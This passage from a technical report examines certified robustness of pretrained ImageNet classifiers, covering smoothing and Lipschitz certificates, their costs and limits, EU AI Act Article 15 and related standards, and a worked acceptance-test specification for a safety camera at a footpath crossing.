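The formula reverses the earlier calculation for a flat boundary between two classes. It uses the share of noisy copies that keep their class to find the distance to the boundary. Real boundaries curve, but Cohen and colleagues proved that no classifier with the same share of votes can lose its majority after a smaller change than one with a flat boundary.

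The number of noisy copies limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same class, $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is 0.9993, and the radius for $\sigma=0.5$ is 1.60. With 100,000 copies, the radius is 1.91, so ten times the computation adds only 0.31. Stronger noise allows a larger radius but causes more errors. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) therefore chooses the noise strength separately for each image.

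The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of a picture. A buyer who downloads the pretrained model and runs it once per picture, without noise, is using a different classifier that the guarantee doesn't cover. Each new picture also needs its own batch of noisy copies, so nobody can compute its guarantee before deployment.

### How large a certified change is

Spread evenly over the 150,528 input values of a 224-pixel image, a change of length 0.5 alters each by

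$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx0.0013,$$

or about a third of one brightness step. The table gives the length of some larger changes.

| Change to a 224-pixel image | Length |
|---|---|
| Every value by a third of a brightness step | 0.5 |
| Every value by one step | 1.5 |
| Every value by four steps, the usual limit in attack tests | 6.1 |
| A one-pixel sideways shift of a vertical edge between black and white | 26 |
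| Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$ | 194 |

A certificate with a radius of 0.5 covers some changes to a small area, such as a change of seven steps across a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, but it doesn't cover making the whole picture one step brighter. To obtain this certificate, the model must classify pictures with noise whose length is almost 400 times the radius.

### Lipschitz certificates

Another kind of certificate divides the margin by an upper bound $K$ on the network's Lipschitz constant, and it needs no noise or confidence level. For two classes, where the sign of a single score $f(x)$ decides the prediction, the certified radius is $|f(x)|/K$.

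Multiplying the bounds for a network's layers gives a valid $K$, but usually one that is far too large. If each of 30 layers has a bound 20% above its real effect, the product is too large by a factor of $1.2^{30}\approx237$, and the radius shrinks by the same factor. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building a network from operations that preserve lengths or never increase them. The network's matrices only rotate or reflect their inputs. It replaces ordinary convolutions, which combine neighboring values, with shifts that move parts of the feature map sideways or up and down. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel can preserve all lengths only if it is a shift, with or without a change of sign.

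One run through the network is enough to certify an image, but accuracy is low. The largest model has two billion parameters and classifies 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, about the same as AlexNet. A buyer also can't add this certificate to an existing pretrained model, because the network has to be designed and trained for it.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Later systems remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before applying a strong classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* describes a typical setup with a 552-million-parameter denoiser, a 305-million-parameter classifier called BEiT, and 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

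*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tests smoothing with a ResNet-50 and with a denoiser and BEiT. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares methods at a radius of 1 and introduces a new one, GenEllips. The table combines figures from both papers with those for LipNeXt.

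| Method | Radius | Certified accuracy (%) | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 0.14 | 41.2 | 1 run |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 47.6 | 2,000 runs |
| Denoiser and BEiT | 0.5 | 51.6 | 10,000 runs |
| LipNeXt, trained for the larger radius | 1 | 22.4 | 1 run |
| GenEllips | 1 | 45.7 | 2.7 minutes |
| Diffusion denoising | 1 | 54.3 | 25.6 minutes |
| DensePure, with repeated denoising | 1 | 67.0 | 36.5 minutes |

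For a fixed classifier, certified accuracy can't rise as the radius increases, so the higher figures for denoising at a radius of 1 must come from different settings. GenEllips doesn't provide a strict proof, because it estimates the Lipschitz constant of its image encoder instead of bounding it.

Certification lowers accuracy and takes a lot of computing time. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), BEiT alone classifies 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly. In the test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the smoothed system with BEiT reached 59.4% at a radius of zero. At 25.6 minutes per image, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take almost two and a half years on one such machine, although many machines could share the work.

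LipNeXt takes little compute to run and may still improve with size. In a test with 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of leveling off.

### Certified predictions can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, mainly because a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every image "toucan" would get a certificate for every image at any radius. An attacked image can also get one if the attack has pushed it far enough into the wrong class.

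The results of Zargarbashi and colleagues show that this is a practical problem. At a radius of 0.5, the system with BEiT certified 68.4% of images, but only 51.6% were both certified and correct, so about a quarter of its certified predictions were wrong. For the smoothed ResNet-50, about an eighth were wrong. Testers can exclude these errors from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels. In deployment the correct labels are unknown, and wrong predictions receive the same kind of certificate as right ones.

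Cullen and colleagues also object that attackers need not keep their changes small by the chosen measure. A slight rotation or shift can be very large by this measure, as the example of the black and white edge shows, and is unlikely to fall within the radius. Seeing the radius for each image also tells an attacker where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. More broadly, they worry about "security theater", in which a company that believes its model is guaranteed may neglect other defenses.

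Even a limited proof rules out some attacks. Cullen and colleagues accept this but think that the word "guarantee" will mislead people who do not know the limits. This is a strong criticism of how people present certificates, but it does not affect the mathematics. A certifier can answer much of it by stating the radius, the kinds of change the certificate covers and the share of certified predictions that were wrong in testing.

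A guarantee with a radius of 0.5 does not cover fog, snow or a dirty lens, however carefully it is worded. For these, a certifier needs random tests like PRoA's, with a realistic range for each condition, and even those tests apply only to the conditions they include.

### Cheaper certificates

Much recent work focuses on reducing the computation that certification requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by calculating the effect of noise from a linear approximation of the model around each image. Its certificates presumably depend on how accurate that approximation is.

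Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the embedding instead of the final class, so one method can serve many uses of a pretrained encoder such as CLIP. They smooth the encoder by averaging its embeddings over noisy copies. Let $S$ be the average of $(1+\text{cosine similarity})/2$ between the original encoder's embeddings of the clean image and of its noisy copies. After any change of length up to $\epsilon$, the smoothed embedding has a cosine similarity to the original one of at least

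$$2\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\epsilon/\sigma\big)-1.$$

If the average similarity under noise of strength 0.5 is 0.90, then $S=0.95$, and a change of length 0.25 cannot lower the similarity below about 0.75.

Zargarbashi and colleagues save far more computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. Their method, ProxC, runs the slow certification procedure on 200 to 500 unlabeled images before deployment. It then sets a confidence threshold that images without a certificate rarely exceed. After deployment, ProxC approves a prediction if the model's confidence on one noisy copy of the image is above the threshold. The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future images receive approval even though an attack has changed their prediction.

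With a ResNet-50 and a radius of 0.14, full smoothing took 2,000 runs per image and reached a certified accuracy of 56.1%. ProxC took 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label, and reached 48.5%. The gap widens quickly as the radius grows. At 0.5, full smoothing reached 47.6% and ProxC reached 28.0%.

To allow for attacks at radius $r$, ProxC has to keep the approval rate for uncertified images below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-r/\sigma)$ rather than 5%. With $\sigma=0.5$, this limit is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The method counts one extra approval as a precaution, so with 500 images the lowest rate it can establish is 1/501, or 0.2%. It therefore can't certify anything at a radius of 0.75 without a larger sample or more noisy copies of each image.

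The 5% is an average over all images, and the rate can be higher for a particular class. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest ProxC for uses that can tolerate occasional false approvals, such as checking large data sets or deciding which images need the full certificate. The guarantee also depends on the unlabeled images being typical of those the model will receive. If the camera moves or the season changes, the buyer has to run the compute-intensive full certificate on a new sample and reset the threshold.

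## What standards and law ask for, and what ImageNet scores can show

Someone has to choose the conditions a guarantee covers and the failure limit it sets. A company selling a classifier in Europe might expect to find both in the EU's AI Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act makes some ethical principles legally binding for high-risk systems.

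### Article 15 of the AI Act

A pretrained ImageNet model is not high-risk in itself, but the Act's high-risk duties apply if someone builds it into a system for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, or into a safety component of certain regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the second group to components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, which excludes, for example, a camera that rejects bruised apples.

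According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would include blur, fog and sensor noise. Adversarial examples come under a separate paragraph on cybersecurity. The care label's Corr and Pert columns thus relate to the resilience requirement, and its Noise column to the cybersecurity one.

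Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no test, robustness metric or threshold. Providers must declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to cover tested robustness too. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but Article 15 doesn't make any of them compulsory. Providers can also achieve robustness through backup and fail-safe plans, which no ImageNet score measures. A mediocre classifier that hands over to a person when it is foggy could therefore be safer than a higher-scoring one with no such plan.

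These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It took effect on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties partly because standards were late.

A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without new certification until it changes the design significantly. A buyer in 2028 could therefore receive a new unit of an old design that nobody has assessed under Article 15. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

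### European standards

Standards written by CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are supposed to turn "appropriate level" into something a company can check. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it fits the law, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets a listed standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

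CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft on computer vision, is the standard closest to ImageNet testing. It defines 39 metrics or groups of metrics, from accuracy and recall to measures for tracking and image generation. It warns that the metrics measure performance at one point in time and do not by themselves guarantee stable performance in every setting. For robustness, it refers readers to another draft, prEN 18229-2.

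That reference is out of date. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page for the same document from DIN, the German standards body, still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its abstract is about transparency. Accuracy has moved to Part 4, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry shows, and robustness has moved to Part 5. DIN lists 4 August 2026 as the start date of its Part 5 project, just under 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply.

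The other parts are further along. CEN and CENELEC have published the standard on quality management. They sent the computer vision draft out for comment in March 2026 and plan to publish it in March 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* page. A cybersecurity standard that covers adversarial examples should go through a similar process and appear in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page.

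To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the first round of national comments is positive, and to deal with the comments in the next version. If a national body objects that a draft lacks a usable threshold, companies may have to use the first version for some time before the objection has any effect.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international series on the robustness of neural networks has three parts. Part 1 is a technical report with background on existing methods (Genorma's entry for *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023*, 2023). Part 2 covers how to choose and apply formal methods, which prove properties mathematically (Genorma's entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*). Part 3, on statistical methods, is the most relevant to ImageNet scores. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft in December 2025.

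Under the draft procedure, the developer first describes where the system will work and which perturbations it will meet there, then sets a threshold and justifies it in writing. Testing covers each perturbation separately where possible, and also meaningful combinations. After deployment, the operator regularly collects representative data and checks it against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

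Developers can choose among several metrics. One is the drop in performance between normal and altered conditions, and the system counts as robust if the drop is below the threshold. Like relative mCE, this rule would favor the "toucan" classifier. Another metric is the share of individual tests that fail, which could be a flip probability or an error rate. For adversarial robustness, the draft suggests the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation. RobustBench takes the same approach, while the care label uses a search for the smallest epsilon.

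The draft contains no numerical thresholds. It also lets a developer who set none at the start choose one after seeing the model's baseline performance, so a lenient developer could pick a threshold the model is sure to meet. For this reason, Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the limit. They find no numerical definition of acceptable risk in American or Chinese rules either.

Standards define "robustness" differently. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual definition to ISO/IEC, as the degree to which a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". No finite test could establish that. The narrower German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, separates adversarial robustness from corruption robustness and counts shifts and rotations as corruption, whereas ImageNet-P treats them as perturbations.

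### Aviation

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists approximate failure rates for aircraft software assurance levels, from one failure in a thousand hours for minor functions to one in a billion hours for the most critical. The most critical level in cars corresponds to about one failure in a hundred million hours.

These limits apply to a function of the whole aircraft, such as flight control. The software standard, DO-178C, mainly prescribes a traceable development process, and it states that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified like that of a random hardware failure. Neither the limits nor the process includes an image test. The amended EU aviation rules also require the Commission to consider the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, when it regulates AI safety components in aircraft.

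| Scheme | Robustness test | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | None | None for robustness | "Appropriate level" |
| European computer vision draft | Left to another standard | 39 entries, mainly for accuracy and quality | None for robustness |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 draft | Several types, chosen by the developer | Drop in performance, failure rate or probability of failure | Set by the developer, with reasons |
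| Aviation | No image test | Failures per hour | One in 1,000 to one in a billion hours |

ImageNet classifiers are far from meeting aviation's limits. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36 million in a thousand hours. Lohn calculates that a classifier would need 99.999997% accuracy to make only one error in that time. ResNet-18 would make about 10,900 errors in the first hour if the pictures were as hard as ImageNet's. This comparison is harsh, because a real system can combine many frames and ignore a single wrong one.

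Engineers can also build a reliable system from less reliable parts, provided the parts fail independently. If two classifiers each miss 1% of objects independently, both miss the same object once in 10,000 times. But fog affects both at once. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the chance of a joint miss is

$$0.01^2 + 0.3\times0.01\times0.99 \approx 0.0031,$$

or 31 in 10,000. A second ImageNet model behind the same lens is a poor backup. A radar sensor would be better.

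### A self-certified emotion classifier

Companies can practice on existing checklists until the standards are finished. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) did this with a small emotion-recognition network from an art installation, which uses a webcam to detect the viewer's mood from their face and changes the film accordingly. They used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, the research organization that also helped create the care label, and checked two of its six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

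Their starting model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with 53.9% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing. But its average confidence was only about 27%, and the entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes, was 1.38. The maximum for four classes is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. The model was spreading its probability almost evenly and picking the class that was slightly ahead, which couldn't be seen from its accuracy alone.

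They rebuilt the model with over 300,000 parameters instead of about 1,700, added a third set of photographs, and labeled the faces by gender, race and age group. They also replaced 28 generic image alterations with ones that imitate the installation's conditions, including dim light, blur, hair and head coverings. Accuracy rose to 68.2%, above their minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 78.7%. They concluded that the model met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions.

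The rise in confidence is weaker evidence of reliability than claimed. The first model's accuracy was twice its confidence. It was trained with a loss based on the angle between the output and the target, which stays the same if every output doubles, so rescaling the outputs might have raised the confidence without changing any predictions. The new model's confidence is about 10 points above its accuracy, so a system that relied on it to decide when to ask for help would ask too rarely.

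The new model's average also obscures much lower accuracy in some cases. On blurred images it was 54.9% accurate, below the 60% minimum for the whole test. Autischer and colleagues accepted this because the installation's operators can control blur. For people aged 70 or over, accuracy was 45.6%, and the team could not find more training pictures for that group. They acknowledge that this would have to be solved before the model was put to other uses. The model would have failed on both counts under a rule with a minimum for every condition. The robustness test also used the same types of alteration as the training, so it shows little about how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

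Passing the catalogue has no legal effect, because the catalogue is not a harmonized standard and does not replace the Act's own assessment procedure. The exercise was still useful because it led the researchers to measure performance by age and by type of image damage, which the original documentation had not covered.

### Do synthetic corruptions predict natural changes?

An ImageNet-C score can support a claim about resilience under Article 15 only if the effect of synthetic corruption predicts the effect of real corruption. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues) reports the largest test of this. It covers 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including synthetic corruptions and new, unaltered photographs.

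More accurate models tend to do better on any new test, so a plain comparison would mostly measure accuracy. They therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the standard ones, using models with ordinary training. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

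If ordinary models with 76% standard accuracy reach 63% on the new photographs, a specially trained model with the same standard accuracy that reaches 64% has an effective robustness of one point, however well it handles artificial noise. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Shankar and colleagues also found no benefit from training on synthetic damage when they tested models on video.

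Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They collected 1,000 photographs with real blur and compared them with the four artificial blurs of ImageNet-C. Training a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered its average error on the artificial blurs from 65% to 45%. The improvement on real blurs was about a third as large, from 58.7% to 51.7%. The same training lowered the error on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 63.9% to 53.2%, but did not help with photographs of shops from other countries.

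The two studies are compatible. Many of Taori and colleagues' natural tests changed the objects, viewpoints or selection of photographs, and training on noisy images does little to prepare a model for those changes. Real blur resembles artificial blur much more closely than those changes resemble noise. A good ImageNet-C result therefore gives a buyer moderate evidence that a model will handle similar damage from a real camera, but only weak evidence that it will work in a new location.

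Even similar damage can differ in important ways. Real fog thickens with distance. If visibility $V$ is the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains, the share left at distance $d$ is

$$0.05^{\,d/V}.$$

In fog with a visibility of 50 meters, an object 5 meters away keeps 74% of its contrast and one 25 meters away keeps 22%. ImageNet-C adds fog without accounting for distance, so near and distant objects can look equally foggy. It also tests blur and noise separately, although a real camera can add both at once in poor light, when it lengthens the exposure or amplifies the signal.

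Baek, Park and colleagues tested such effects with a real camera in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). Their data set, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 pictures taken in a controlled setup under different lighting and camera settings. Training on these variations as well as on digital alterations made a model more robust on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES. Existing methods for detecting unfamiliar images performed poorly on the new pictures, which is a problem for any system that relies on such a detector to trigger its backup. The team also found that better camera settings could improve accuracy considerably without a larger model, so a buyer with a fixed camera has reason to try that before paying for a more robust classifier.

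### Identical scores, different behavior

A more basic limit applies to every score, however realistic the images. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that two models can agree on every check based on their predictions and still behave differently after deployment. These checks include accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage, which is the share of answer sets that contain the correct answer.

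The proof constructs such a pair. Take a feature $v$ that is zero in every test image, for instance a date stamp in the corner. Model $f$ ignores it. Model $f'$ is the same except that it adds the feature to its score with a large weight $W$:

$$s_{f'}(x) = s_f(x) + W\,v(x).$$

On the test images the added term is zero, so the two models give identical outputs, and any statistic computed from them is the same for both. The outputs differ once someone switches on the camera's date stamp. If both models were 90% accurate before, 20% of the pictures now have a stamp, and $f'$ gets all of those wrong, the accuracy of $f'$ falls to 72% while that of $f$ stays at 90%.

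If the feature varies only slightly in the test, rather than being completely absent, the two models' scores differ only slightly. In one check where the feature varied by up to 0.1, the gap in coverage stayed below 0.005, while a measure of how the models used their inputs still differed by about 0.4.

The theorem doesn't show that such models are common. Shakhovska and colleagues describe their pair as proof that the problem can exist, though a deliberately planted trigger or a sensor fault that is rare in testing would have the same form. They conclude that detection requires access to the model's internals, such as its weights or gradients. That holds when the set of test conditions is fixed. A tester who added date stamps to some test images would expose $f'$ immediately, but would need to think of trying them. Inspecting a network with millions of weights is also hard, so the practical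 answer is to combine some inspection with more varied tests. Buyers who download an ImageNet model have its weights, but those who use one through a web service depend on the vendor or an outside auditor with access.

### A specification for one camera

Neither law nor standards set a threshold, so the buyer has to write one. For example, in a loading yard where forklifts and trucks cross a footpath, a camera might photograph the crossing and a lamp warn pedestrians whenever a pretrained ImageNet classifier detects a vehicle. The system groups the model's vehicle classes into one answer and all its other classes into a second. The limits below are illustrative.

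The specification first identifies the exact weights, the grouping of classes, the camera and its settings, the image size and the processor. It then lists the operating conditions.

| Condition | Range covered | Corruptions for choosing a model | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Any position of the sun | Brightness, contrast | Glare and hard shadows |
| Dusk | Down to 10 lux | Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur | Noise and blur together |
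| Fog | Visibility of at least 50 m | Fog | Thickening with distance |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm per hour | Spatter | Reflections on wet ground |
| Dirty lens | Up to 10% covered | Spatter, frosted glass blur | A spot that stays in the same place |
| Rain at dusk | Both ranges above | Spatter with shot noise | Headlights on wet ground |

Outside these ranges the lamp stays on, which is the kind of fail-safe plan that Article 15 mentions. A light meter, a rain gauge and a visibility sensor detect when the weather is out of range, and staff check the lens every day. The system does not use the classifier's own confidence for this, since it may be high when the model is wrong.

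The buyer applies the corruptions to clear photographs of the yard and compares candidate models on each corruption separately. The buyer rejects any model with a poor result, and the rest must still pass the acceptance test, which uses real photographs from the yard.

The result of that test depends on two metrics. The miss rate is the share of vehicle passages in which the lamp is off when the vehicle reaches a painted line. The false alarm rate is the share of pictures of an empty crossing in which the lamp is on. Both need a limit, because a classifier that always answers "vehicle" has a miss rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100%.

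The limit on the miss rate should depend on the harm a miss could cause. Suppose vehicles cross 200 times a day and a pedestrian is waiting on one occasion in 50. At a miss rate of 1%, the system misses a waiting pedestrian about once in 25 working days. The owner might accept this if drivers must stop at the footpath anyway and the lamp is a second safeguard. If the owner can accept only one miss in 250 working days, the limit must be 0.1%. A limit of 1% is far too strict for 1,000 separate classes but realistic for broad groups, as the *LAION-C* results on clean images showed.

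For a miss limit of 1%, the exact binomial test at 95% confidence allows no misses in 299 passages or at most two in 628. The larger test is less likely to fail a good model. A model with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 97% chance of passing it, compared with 74% for the smaller test. If results are independent across the six conditions, the model's chance of passing all six is 85% with the larger test and 17% with the smaller. The specification therefore requires 628 passages in each condition, or 3,768 in total, with at most two misses per condition. For false alarms, a limit of 5% requires 124 pictures of the empty crossing in each condition, with at most two errors. A miss limit of 0.1% would require about 6,300 passages per condition.

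Each passage contributes one picture, because neighboring frames are not independent. Passages on the same foggy morning also resemble each other, so the pictures for each condition must come from at least 15 different days. Collecting them may take a full winter. Until the classifier passes the test for a condition, the lamp stays on whenever that condition occurs.

The buyer repeats the acceptance test after any change to the weights, the camera, the image processing or the view of the crossing, or when a new type of vehicle comes into use. A new processor or number format also requires a retest because, according to the ISO/IEC draft, a change of arithmetic can affect robustness. The buyer also repeats the test after any accident or near miss in which the lamp was off.

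Slow changes, such as a lens gradually clouding over, need regular monitoring. Each month a person reviews 300 randomly chosen passages, and three or more misses trigger a full retest. If the model still misses 0.1% of vehicles, this check would trigger a needless retest in about 0.4% of months. If the miss rate had risen to 2%, it would trigger a retest in 94% of months. A sensor in the ground should select the passages, because the classifier's own log omits the vehicles it missed.
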